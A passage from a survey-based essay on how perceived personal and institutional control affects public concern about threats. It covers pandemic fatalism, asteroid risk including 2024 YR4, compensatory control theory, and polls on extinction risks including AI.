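People who had read no message thought that one infected person would infect about 29 others and had a nearly 11 percent chance of dying. The official American estimate of the chance of dying was between 1.8 and 3.4 percent. The messages only partly corrected beliefs about how many people one person would infect. The average estimate fell to 21 among people who read that the figure was two and to 26 among people who read that it was five. Many participants ignored or misunderstood the message, and about half still gave a number above six.

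Reading anything about contagion might make people more careful, so the useful comparison is between the two groups that read a message. Their messages differed only in the number given. The table shows the percentage of people who said they were likely or extremely likely to take each precaution.

| Precaution | Period | Read that R0 is 2 | Change among those who read 5 | Statistically significant? |
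|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid people at high risk | Next week | 93.2% | −2.3 points | Yes |
| Avoid people at high risk | In two months | 93.7% | −2.6 points | Yes |
| Wash hands frequently | Next week | 98.1% | −0.6 points | No |
| Wash hands frequently | In two months | 98.4% | −1.3 points | Yes |
| Work from home | Next week | 46.5% | −2.8 points | No |
| Work from home | In two months | 46.6% | −1.9 points | No |

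People who read the more alarming number were less willing to take each precaution, which Akesson and colleagues called the fatalism effect. To measure this effect for each additional person that participants thought a carrier would infect, they essentially divided the difference in willingness by the difference in estimates. The higher number raised the average estimate by about 5 people and lowered willingness to avoid people at high risk by about 2.5 points, so each additional person in the estimate lowered that willingness by about half a point.

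The numbers were assigned at random, so the result can't be due to careful people already holding different beliefs. It is still fragile, because only three of the six differences are statistically significant, and none would be after a strict correction for testing six outcomes. Nearly everyone intended to wash their hands, which left little room for change. The study also measured intentions rather than behavior, among volunteers on a survey website in the first weeks of a frightening event. However, all six differences point the same way, and the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who had rushed through the survey.

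### Why a more contagious virus might make people less careful

Akesson and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model that does not involve fear. Let p be the chance that a man catches the virus even if he keeps away from his friends, for instance while buying food. Let q be the chance that his friends infect him if he sees them. If the two risks are independent, his chance of infection when he socializes is p + q − pq. Staying away lowers it to p, so the benefit is q(1 − p).

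A more contagious virus raises both p and q. A higher q makes staying away from his friends more valuable, because they are more likely to infect him, but a higher p makes it less valuable, because he is more likely to catch the virus anyway. The table uses invented numbers to show how the net effect changes.

| How contagious he thinks the virus is | p, risk if he stays away | q, risk from friends | Total risk if he socializes | Benefit of staying away, q(1 − p) |
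|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Moderately | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Very | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Extremely | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

He has as much reason to stay away from his friends when he thinks the virus is extremely contagious as when he thinks it is only slightly contagious, and more reason when he thinks it is somewhere in between. If believing the virus is more contagious raises p and q by equal amounts, fatalism sets in once p + q exceeds 1, which can happen only if he thinks he has at least a 75 percent chance of infection when he socializes. If it raises p much faster than q, fatalism can set in at a much lower risk.

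The alarming number therefore reduces the man's response efficacy but not his self-efficacy. The extended parallel process model also predicts that people give up when a threat exceeds their ability to deal with it, but it attributes this to fear, whereas Akesson's man can give up while calm.

The model fits the clearest effect awkwardly. That effect was on avoiding people at high risk, which mainly protects those people rather than the person avoiding them. The researchers reply that p and q can stand for someone else's risk, so a woman who thinks her grandfather is bound to catch the virus anyway may see less harm in visiting him. They also offer an explanation that concerns the whole population. In a standard model of epidemics, lowering R0 from 2 to 1 prevents an outbreak that would otherwise infect about 15 percent of people at its peak, but lowering it from 26 to 25 reduces the peak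 by only half a percentage point. Someone who believes the virus is that contagious could reasonably think that everyone's efforts achieve almost nothing.

That second explanation is a loss of collective efficacy. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because Akesson and colleagues did not ask participants how much they thought precautions would help them or the country.

The model may also explain an apparent conflict with the American surveys that Layne describes, in which people who overestimated the number of cases near them worried more and took *more* precautions. If many neighbors are infected, socializing is what mostly looks dangerous, since a person can still hide at home, but if the virus seems to spread almost unstoppably, home looks dangerous too. But the link with case numbers is only a correlation, and worried people may assume that there are more cases.

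People's fatalism can also change without any change in the facts about the virus. In an experiment by Hayes and Clerk, reported in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, a message that the pandemic was unstoppable made people more fatalistic, while one about the effectiveness of people's efforts made them less so. Fear seems to explain little of people's fatalism. In *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*, a survey of about 800 South Koreans, beliefs about threat and efficacy together with the other predictors accounted for only 3 percent of the differences in fatalism.

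### Bird flu and the next pandemic

In November 2026, bird flu was spreading across American farms. Experts warned that if it circulated alongside seasonal flu, a new virus able to spread between people could emerge (Gray, 2026, *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*). Most people never go near an infected flock, so for now farmers and government agencies have most of the control over this danger.

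Many Americans doubt that those agencies are ready. In July, KFF (2026), a health research organization, found that four in ten adults thought the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, while about a third thought it was more prepared. In June, *Poll: Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (Brownstein, 2026) reported on a survey about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency. If the pattern in Dryhurst's data holds, less trust in government should make people slightly more concerned. But people who trust the authorities less tend to follow less of their advice, so a loss of trust could leave the public a little more worried and worse protected.

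However, people can doubt preparedness without being worried. KFF also found that much of the public had no opinion yet about the government's response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People may pay little attention to an outbreak they can do nothing about, or this one may have been too far away.

The fatalism experiment is the most direct evidence on whether concern persists when protection seems useless. People who read the higher number became less willing to take precautions and less optimistic about their future. For each additional person they thought a carrier would infect, the share who were optimistic fell by about one percentage point. They evidently did not cope with a seemingly unstoppable virus by convincing themselves that all would be well. However, optimism about the future also depends on jobs and money, and participants answered within minutes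 of reading the message.

To find out whether such gloom lasts, researchers could ask the same people how much they worry before a vaccine exists, after scientists announce one, and after they have received it. If people worry mainly because they lack control, worry should fall as soon as they hear that a vaccine is coming. If they worry mainly when they can do something, worry should rise at the announcement and fall only after the injection.

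## Asteroid impact: a danger only governments and space agencies can act on

People can lower their own chance of catching a virus, but only governments and space agencies could deflect an asteroid, if anyone could. Researchers can therefore use asteroids to study how people respond to a danger that only proxy control, meaning action by others on their behalf, can prevent.

### The size of the danger

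The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison concluded in 1994 that an asteroid more than 1.5 kilometers across could threaten modern civilization. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* puts the chance of such an impact at about one in several hundred thousand per year and the death toll at perhaps a quarter of the world's population.

*The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a draft chapter for a book on comets and asteroids, estimates the average number of deaths per year by dividing the deaths from one impact by the number of years between impacts of that size.

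| Kind of impact | Average interval | Deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia | A few centuries | 14,000 | Tens |
| Just large enough to ruin harvests worldwide | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | About 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

Most of the average toll comes from the middle row, because smaller impacts kill too few people and larger ones are too rare. A toll of 3,000 deaths a year among the 5 billion people then alive is a risk of about 1 in 1.7 million per person per year. Morrison and colleagues also included the tsunamis that large ocean impacts would cause, and put a person's lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000, with a plausible range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. For the average American, that was higher than the risk of dying in an earthquake, flood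 or severe storm.

That figure is now out of date. In 1993 astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of the asteroids a kilometer across. They have since found far more, and NASA researchers now think Earth is probably safe from a devastating impact for the next thousand years. Space agencies have reduced the estimated risk mostly by finding and tracking asteroids and ruling them out as threats, without deflecting any that threatened Earth. NASA has yet to locate most of the asteroids larger than 140 meters.

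### Why Slovic expected people not to care

*Risk to civilization*, which looks back on a 1981 NASA workshop, describes impact risks as "almost undiscussed and undebated", although some members had put the yearly chance that an impact would destroy civilization at about 1 in 100,000. Slovic's work on dread risk might instead suggest that asteroids should terrify people, since an impact would be catastrophic and beyond ordinary people's control.

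Morrison and colleagues listed reasons to expect either response. They thought people might be unconcerned because nature seems more benign than technology, and because people usually take precautions against a natural disaster only after living through one. They also thought a low probability discourages people from protecting themselves more than terrible consequences encourage them. Very large death tolls move people little. People also like protection to be complete, so they may undervalue a defense that would stop only some asteroids.

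The researchers also had reasons to expect people to want action. The dinosaurs' fate shows that such impacts happen, and credible scientists were warning about them. Governments already spent money on less probable dangers, and the risk would remain uncontrollable without action.

According to this argument, having no control over a danger raises concern, but partial control may do little to win support for a defense. A space agency can offer only partial control, so a public that demanded certainty might reject the only protection available.

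Slovic and Peterson then surveyed 200 students at the University of Oregon, shortly after Newsweek ran a cover story on asteroid impact in November 1992. Only about a quarter of the students had heard of the danger. All 200 read seven pages of news articles about it before rating 24 hazards on 11 scales.

The students gave asteroid impact extreme ratings for being uncontrollable, catastrophic, unknown and distant in time. But they ranked it 14th of the 24 hazards for risk to the American public, above floods and air travel and below earthquakes and hurricanes. This fits Slovic's other data, in which lack of control was weakly linked to judged riskiness.

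The control question also differed from the one in the 1978 study, which asked about a person's own skill and diligence. The Oregon scale asked how well *scientists* could control the risk. The students were therefore reporting little proxy control, not just a lack of personal control.

Many were also unsure what a long average interval means. They read that scientists expect a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years. Afterward, 56 percent of the students agreed that "we don't really have to worry about this threat in our own lifetimes", and 38 percent agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. If the interval is 500,000 years, the chance of an impact is 1 in 10,000 over the next 50 years and about 1 percent over the next 5,000. The 56 percent therefore had a reasonable view of their own risk. The 38 percent were probably right, but they had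 no grounds for being sure and seem to have treated a small chance as zero. At the other extreme, 6 percent expected a catastrophic impact within 50 years.

### Strong support for watching the sky

In polls, Americans rank monitoring asteroids at or near the top of what NASA should do. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 adults. Sixty percent called monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit Earth a top priority, 30 percent called it an important but lower priority, and 9 percent thought it unimportant or not worth doing. Only 12 percent gave top priority to sending astronauts to the moon.

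Men and women gave almost identical answers. The parties differed by seven points (64 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans), compared with about 40 points on monitoring the climate. VOA News' *Americans to NASA* describes an AP-NORC poll in which two-thirds of respondents said monitoring asteroids, comets and other events in space was very or extremely important.

These results do not show that Americans worry much about asteroids. Pew had them rate each of NASA's tasks separately, and a person who has not thought about asteroids for years could still call watching for them a top priority, since it might save a city. Respondents could also give top priority to as many tasks as they liked, without saying what other spending they would give up. Those who had heard a lot about NASA were more likely than others to give top priority to each of the nine tasks, so some of the support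 probably reflects enthusiasm for the agency.

The Oregon survey came closest to measuring concern and support together. It covered students' perceived risk and their support for tracking and defense, but not how often they worried. The students modestly supported detection, wanted more data before anyone built a defense, and largely opposed using weapons in space, even against an approaching asteroid. Support was strongest among students who trusted both scientists and the government, and weakest among those who feared the militarization of space or thought the next major impact was very far off.

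Trust in the authorities therefore went with more support for action here, whereas Alan Marsh had found that people who trusted the authorities were less willing to protest. Perhaps this is because protest challenges the authorities, while a tracking program relies on experts, and people who trust the experts expect them to spend the money well. If so, the same trust could leave someone unworried about asteroids and in favor of paying NASA to look for them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the sample was two hundred students in one university town.

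### Did the deflection test change anything?

NASA's deflection of Dimorphos with its DART spacecraft in September 2022 gave the public a vivid reason to believe that someone could control the danger. SpacePolicyOnline's *Pew Poll* (2023) suggested that the test had helped put asteroids at the top of Pew's list, because climate monitoring had ranked narrowly ahead of them in 2018. That earlier survey had 2,541 respondents, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2018). The table shows how many people in each survey called a task a top priority.

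| Task for NASA | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% | −2 |
| Monitor Earth's climate | 63% | 50% | −13 |
| Do basic research on space | 47% | 40% | −7 |
| Search for life and habitable planets | 31% | 16% | −15 |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | −7 |
| Send astronauts to the moon | 13% | 12% | −1 |

Asteroids rose to first place because support for climate monitoring fell. Support for asteroid monitoring slipped by two points, which could be chance.

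DART may still have helped limit the decline in support for asteroid monitoring. Top-priority ratings fell for all nine tasks, and the eight other than asteroid monitoring fell by an average of about eight points. The rating for asteroid monitoring fell less than most. But the rating for returning to the moon, which had nothing to do with DART, fell even less.

The DART test could also have pushed people in opposite directions. Some may have concluded that asteroid defense works and deserves money, and others that NASA has solved the problem and can move on. An unchanged poll total would hide both reactions. Pollsters would have to ask about control, as Slovic and Peterson did, to see whether people's beliefs about it had changed. Students today might rate scientists' control much higher than the Oregon students did, and might object less to the method, since DART deflected its target by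 hitting it and carried no weapon.

In a later poll, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,021 Americans in April, during the Artemis II mission around the moon. Eighty percent had a favorable opinion of NASA, and 90 percent thought it important for the agency to monitor climate, weather and natural disasters. The five goals that respondents rated did not include watching for asteroids, so the poll does not show how important they considered it.

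### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the public had a rare chance to follow a specific asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. Smithsonian magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* put its size at 130 to 300 feet, far too small to end civilization. The asteroid might have struck anywhere along a line from the eastern Pacific to South Asia that included Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai. Scientific American compared the possible damage to that of a hydrogen bomb. UnHerd, citing NASA statistics, reported that asteroids of this size hit about once every 2,000 years.

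At the end of January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was about 1 percent. It was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with a chance above 1 in 1,000 (Howells, *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, 2025). The estimate reached 3.1 percent on February 18, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put the chance at 2.8 percent on the same day. NASA's estimate fell to 1.5 percent the next day, and by February 25 the figure was 0.001 percent.

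The estimated chance rose because astronomers had narrowed down where the asteroid would pass, not because it had moved closer to a collision course. Astronomers can calculate only a stretch of space through which an asteroid will pass on a given date, and this stretch gets shorter as they observe the asteroid for longer. If Earth is still inside the shorter stretch, it fills a larger share of it and the estimated chance of impact rises, but if Earth is outside, the chance falls to almost nothing.

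Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stretch of space the asteroid could pass through is 1.3 million kilometers long, and that it is equally likely to pass through any part of it. Earth is about 13,000 kilometers wide, so the chance of a hit is 1 percent. New observations then cut the stretch to a third of its length. Earth has a one in three chance of still being inside it, which would raise the estimate to 3 percent, and a two in three chance of being outside, which would lower it to zero. The average of 3, 0 and 0 is 1, the original estimate. A rise from 1 to 3 percent is therefore no sign that the next change will also be upward. At 3 percent, the estimate will still end at zero in 97 cases out of 100.

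In reality, the asteroid is more likely to pass through the middle of the stretch than near its ends, so the estimated chance of impact can fall in steps as Earth gets nearer to the edge of the stretch, as it did between February 18 and 25.

People could easily mistake this for a growing danger. Scientific American described the public as increasingly "befuddled" by the changing odds, and UnHerd described people as "riveted" although they were almost certainly safe. These are journalists' impressions, and people can be riveted by a story without worrying about it. Most readers also lived far from the places at risk. Residents of Lagos or Mumbai had more reason for concern, though they would have had almost eight years' notice, which was enough time to leave.

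Earlier writers had expected people to react strongly once an asteroid threat became real. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, written for the OECD, predicted substantial public reactions to future impacts, partly because the news media were already so interested in them. An essay in Big Think argued that a statistical threat does not move people but that a large approaching asteroid would. 2024 YR4 did not lead to an impact. Having a named object and a date did attract attention, but the evidence does not show how worried people were or whether they thought anyone could stop it.

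Scientists reassured the public in two ways. The astronomer Heidi Hammel advised people not to worry about the asteroid but to wear a seat belt when driving, which directed their attention to a danger they could control. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a report for NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, credits international coordination with having "retired" the risk, which astronomers did by measuring the orbit more precisely. The asteroid would have missed Earth anyway, and nobody tried to change its path. But people who followed the news saw experts respond to a threat that then disappeared, which could strengthen belief in proxy control.

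### Do powerless people lean on governments and God?

According to compensatory control theory, people dislike thinking that events are random. When they feel little control over their own lives, they compensate by believing more strongly that something powerful, such as a government or God, is in charge. This could lead them to trust a space agency more than its abilities justify. If the theory is right, people might support asteroid monitoring and seldom worry about asteroids because believing in NASA makes the world feel orderly.

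Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) tested the theory in several experiments in *God and the government*. In the best-known one, participants described a good event from recent months. Some were told to choose an event they had controlled completely, and others one they had not controlled at all. The events were all good so that a bad mood could not explain the results. Participants then rated how far they thought God, or some nonhuman entity, controlled events in the universe. Those who had recalled an uncontrolled event believed more strongly in a controlling God. The effect did not appear when the questions described God as a creator instead.

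The other studies extended the idea to governments. Reduced personal control made participants defend their social and political system more, and across 67 nations, lower personal control was associated with more support for government control. In this theory, God and government can substitute for each other. Kellogg Insight describes a later study in which people supported the government more after learning that scientists thought God was unlikely to intervene in the world.

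The experiment about God had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2018). They published their analysis plan in advance. The table shows average belief in a controlling God, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Recalled an event they controlled | Recalled an event they did not control |
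|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

The Dutch difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the American difference was tiny. The Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the American data were 11 times as likely.

The replication removes the best-known evidence for the theory but does not refute it, because the task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. Participants recalled events they had not controlled, but these were often minor and pleasant, such as a neighbor paying for dinner, and unlikely to make anyone feel helpless. The wider evidence is also weaker than it once looked. A meta-analysis of 55 studies found a moderate effect of threats to control on people's search for order (r = 0.24), but van Elk and Lodder lowered the estimate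 to 0.19 after correcting for an error and for unpublished studies. In seven experiments of their own, they found no evidence that the usual methods make people feel less in control.

In their replication, Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but they found no such link among Dutch people. But believing that God runs the world may also make people feel less in charge. The replication left out the earlier studies of government, which matter more for asteroids.

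Even if the theory is correct, it fits asteroids only loosely. It concerns people's sense of control over their lives as a whole, and the experiments dealt with everyday events. Nobody has personal control over an asteroid, so lacking that control cannot explain why some Americans give monitoring top priority and others do not. People may also support NASA's work simply because only organizations like NASA can do it. The Oregon students who trusted scientists and the government were the most in favor of tracking asteroids, but that may be because they thought the experts were competent.

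People who turn to God instead of the government may see little point in a telescope. Those who turn to NASA may wrongly believe it can already stop asteroids, and so see less need to pay for a telescope.

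## How the public compares threats to human survival

The Oregon students who read about asteroids were rating risks to Americans, so their list also included floods and air travel. Pollsters have instead asked people what is most likely to wipe out the human species. If people fear dangers more when someone can act on them, threats that governments can prevent should rank near the top of the answers.

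### What people name

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, surveyed 1,452 British adults for Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group. They asked people to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. They used a language model to sort the replies into categories, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the British population. Fifty-eight percent named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroids and solar flares, 10 percent natural disasters, and 9 percent AI.

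Climate change came first partly because of how the researchers grouped the answers. They put answers like "world war" that didn't mention nuclear weapons in a separate category. With related categories combined, 75 percent of people named war or weapons of mass destruction, and 65 percent named climate change or another environmental problem.

YouGov instead gives people a list of causes and lets them choose up to three. In the table, the British figures for 2016 come from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people*, and those for 2023 come from Elsey and Moss. The American figures come from two YouGov polls, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Rapture* (2025), which were taken six weeks apart and surveyed about 1,100 adults each.

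| Percentage naming each threat | Britain 2016, from a list | Britain 2023, from a list | Britain 2024, own words | US August 2025, from a list | US September 2025, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 38 | 55 | 42 | 55 | 51 |
| Climate change | 31 | 38 | 58 | 34 | 35 |
| Pandemic | 27 | 29 | 37 | 26 | 26 |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 26 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| AI | 5 | 17 | 9 | 16 | 12 |

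People writing their own answers give whatever comes to mind, while people choosing from a list may tick a threat they have never thought about. In Britain, 17 percent chose AI from YouGov's list in 2023, but only 9 percent named it unprompted in a survey a year later. Nearly everyone in the later survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, so AI's share should have been higher there. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction by AI plausible only when someone mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

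People who choose a threat from a list don't necessarily think it will happen. In another YouGov survey, only a quarter of Americans thought climate change was at all likely to cause human extinction, though about a third had picked it as one of the most likely causes. Some of that third probably thought extinction was unlikely and picked climate change as the least unlikely cause.

### Does control explain the order?

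YouGov's list questions did not ask how much anyone could control each threat. A test of whether perceived control is related to concern therefore has to rely on what people and governments can actually do, which may differ from what respondents believe.

In both American polls, nuclear war came first, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid, with volcanoes and solar flares lower down. This order fits well with how much governments can do about each threat. They could prevent a nuclear war and slow climate change. They can contain some outbreaks and might deflect an asteroid with enough notice, but they can't stop a volcano or a solar flare. Personal control over prevention can't explain the order, because no individual can prevent any of these events.

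AI is an exception to this pattern. Companies build it on purpose and governments could restrict it, but about as many Americans chose AI as chose a volcano or tsunami (15 percent in both polls).

Whether people are to blame for a threat explains the order about as well as whether they can control it, because people can usually stop doing whatever causes the threat. Nuclear war and climate change are both human-made and come first, while AI, which is also human-made, is again the exception. To separate blame from control, researchers could describe the same deadly virus to everyone but tell half of them that it came from an animal and the other half that it escaped from a laboratory. Both versions would be equally hard to contain, so if more people thought the laboratory virus could end humanity, the difference would have to come from blame.

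The pollsters asked people which causes were most likely, so their results favor judged probability as an explanation. A fairer test is how well likelihood predicts concern when a pollster asks about the two separately. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how likely each of nine causes was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it. Anyone who called a cause impossible skipped the question about concern for that cause. The table covers the six causes for which YouGov's article gives both figures.

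| Possible cause of extinction | Think it at least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Across these six causes, the correlation between likelihood and concern is 0.90. Without the act of God it is 0.99, which leaves almost nothing for control or blame to explain. These figures somewhat overstate the role of probability, since people answered both questions in the same survey and may have wanted to be consistent. They also compare hazards rather than individuals, so they don't show whether people who think a hazard is more likely are more concerned about it.

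People don't base these judgments of likelihood on scientific estimates. About a quarter of Americans chose an asteroid, despite NASA's reassuring estimates. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), a commentary by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, also argues that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction and that an asteroid is even less likely to.

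News coverage explains some of the changes over time. In Britain, 5 percent of people chose AI in 2016. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous and senior researchers publicly warned that AI could cause extinction. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 38 to 55 percent between 2016 and 2023, a period that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It seems unlikely that either threat became that much more or less controllable in that time.

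But the pandemic figure rose only from 27 to 29 percent over the same years, even though COVID-19 dominated the news for much of them, so heavy coverage evidently isn't enough to raise concern by much. Perhaps people saw humanity survive one pandemic and concluded that it would survive the next. Vaccines may also have reassured them, which would be an effect of perceived control. The two explanations can't be separated using the polls.

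Perceived control also does not easily explain why groups disagree. In August 2025, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose nuclear war (56 and 55 percent), but 56 percent of Democrats and only 12 percent of Republicans chose climate change. The gap on climate change more likely exists because many Republicans doubt the danger than because they feel less able than Democrats to influence the climate.

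How concerned people say they are also depends on whether the question names a cause. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race before the survey mentioned any cause. Later in the survey, 66 percent said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it, although anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the end of the human race. YouGov called the mismatch an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. But the questions measured concern rather than probability, and naming nuclear weapons may have given people something to picture.

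An act of God is the only cause in the table that many more people thought likely than were concerned about. Nobody can prevent it, so it should cause unusual concern if a lack of control makes people afraid. People who trust God may find it reassuring that God is in control. Others may look forward to the end. In YouGov's poll about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful to heaven, 9 percent of Americans said that thinking about the end of the world made them more excited than scared, 17 percent were more scared than excited, 22 percent felt both equally, and 52 percent felt neither.

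### Beliefs about who controls the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, used six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire about the end of the world. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before surveying 1,409 Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and nonreligious Americans.

The questionnaire has 25 items that measure five beliefs. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists them: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence a person has over the outcome, and whether the end will ultimately be good or bad. The fourth is a form of perceived control, but "the outcome" could mean several things. An activist might take it to mean whether a nuclear war happens, which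 is control over prevention. A believer might take it to mean whether she will be saved when the world ends, which is closer to control over survival.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples of each: debt crises for economic risk, natural disasters for environmental risk, nuclear war for geopolitical risk, pandemics for societal risk, and AI for technological risk. About 280 people considered each kind. They rated how severe it was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending a tenth of the country's economic output, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

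The next table combines results from UBC Psychology, DW, StudyFinds, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026). A dash means that none of these sources mentions a link.

| Belief about the end of the world | Perceived severity of the risk | Tolerance of the risk | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will come soon | Higher | — | Higher |
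| Humans will cause it | Higher | — | Higher |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | — | — | Lower |
| I have influence over the outcome | — | Higher | Higher |
| It will ultimately be good | — | Higher | Higher |

People who felt they had influence over the end of the world were more willing to accept drastic government action, while people who expected God to bring it about were less willing. This is the clearest evidence on threats to human survival that personal control and control by God have opposite effects on whether people want something done. It is much weaker evidence about fear, because the summaries link perceived severity to beliefs that humans will cause the end and that it is near, but not to personal control. The summaries also don't give the size of each link, so they don't show whether personal control matters more or less than who causes the end. StudyFinds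 reports that end-of-world beliefs together accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate.

People who felt influential both tolerated more risk and wanted more drastic action, which is odd because someone who can live with a danger has less reason to want martial law to prevent it. Billet told DW that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe both that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. In Miller's account, a person who can act need not fear the worst, so a sense of control could also make a danger seem both bearable and worth fighting.

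Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would claim influence over the end of the world, call it a good thing, accept the risk and approve of martial law. The researchers were puzzled to find this combination of answers among people who expected a good end. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained it, but testing for those would not detect a habit of agreeing. That habit can't explain why people who expected God to end the world gave less support to extreme action.

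According to StudyFinds, Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs, including belief in divine causation and belief in personal influence. This fits poorly with the idea in compensatory control theory that people turn to God when they feel powerless, although group averages do not show that the same individuals held both beliefs.

The survey has other limits. Participants answered the questions about the end of the world before they rated the risks, which may have affected their ratings. The five categories also combined very different dangers, including a debt crisis, which would not threaten human survival. "The end of the world" clearly meant different things to different participants, and some told the researchers that they had in mind the collapse or transformation of civilization, not extinction. Nearly a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime,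 but only 14 percent of Americans told YouGov that the end predicted in the Book of Revelation would come that soon. The two figures are compatible, because people can expect the end of the world without expecting the biblical one.

### Concern about AI

In 2025, few people ranked AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction, but many expressed concern when pollsters asked about AI alone. These answers can be consistent, because someone can believe that AI may well end humanity and still think three other threats are likelier to do so first.

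Recent poll figures on AI vary widely with the question. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to a YouGov survey for Yahoo News relayed in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in a poll that began in late May 2026. Four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. News coverage may have raised that figure, because the release came three weeks after a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies resigned with a public warning. People may also find it easier to say they are concerned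 about a *potential* threat than to call extinction likely.

As in the insurance experiments, people are split in a way these percentages don't show. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but half the respondents put the chance at around 15 percent or more.

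Few people treat AI as a political priority. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named it as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought it likely to cause extinction but did not name it. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because they could name only two of all the issues in politics. People do care about extinction when researchers ask about it directly. In the five studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2,147 people in the United States and China generally considered preventing it a priority for society. Jain argues that AI will seem a theoretical danger until voters see its effects in their own lives. The poll doesn't show whether this is right or whether voters see the danger but not what they could do about it, a possibility suggested by Fuld and Nevin's reasoning.

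AI also differs from the other threats because losing control is part of the danger. In the Yahoo survey, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. That is ten points more than expected it to destroy humanity, so some people must have expected humans to lose control and survive. But these answers are predictions about machines, and a person who expects humans to lose control eventually may still think that voters or governments could prevent it now.

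Polls show more clearly how much control people *want*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. People who ask for proxy control do not necessarily expect to get it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party would handle it better.

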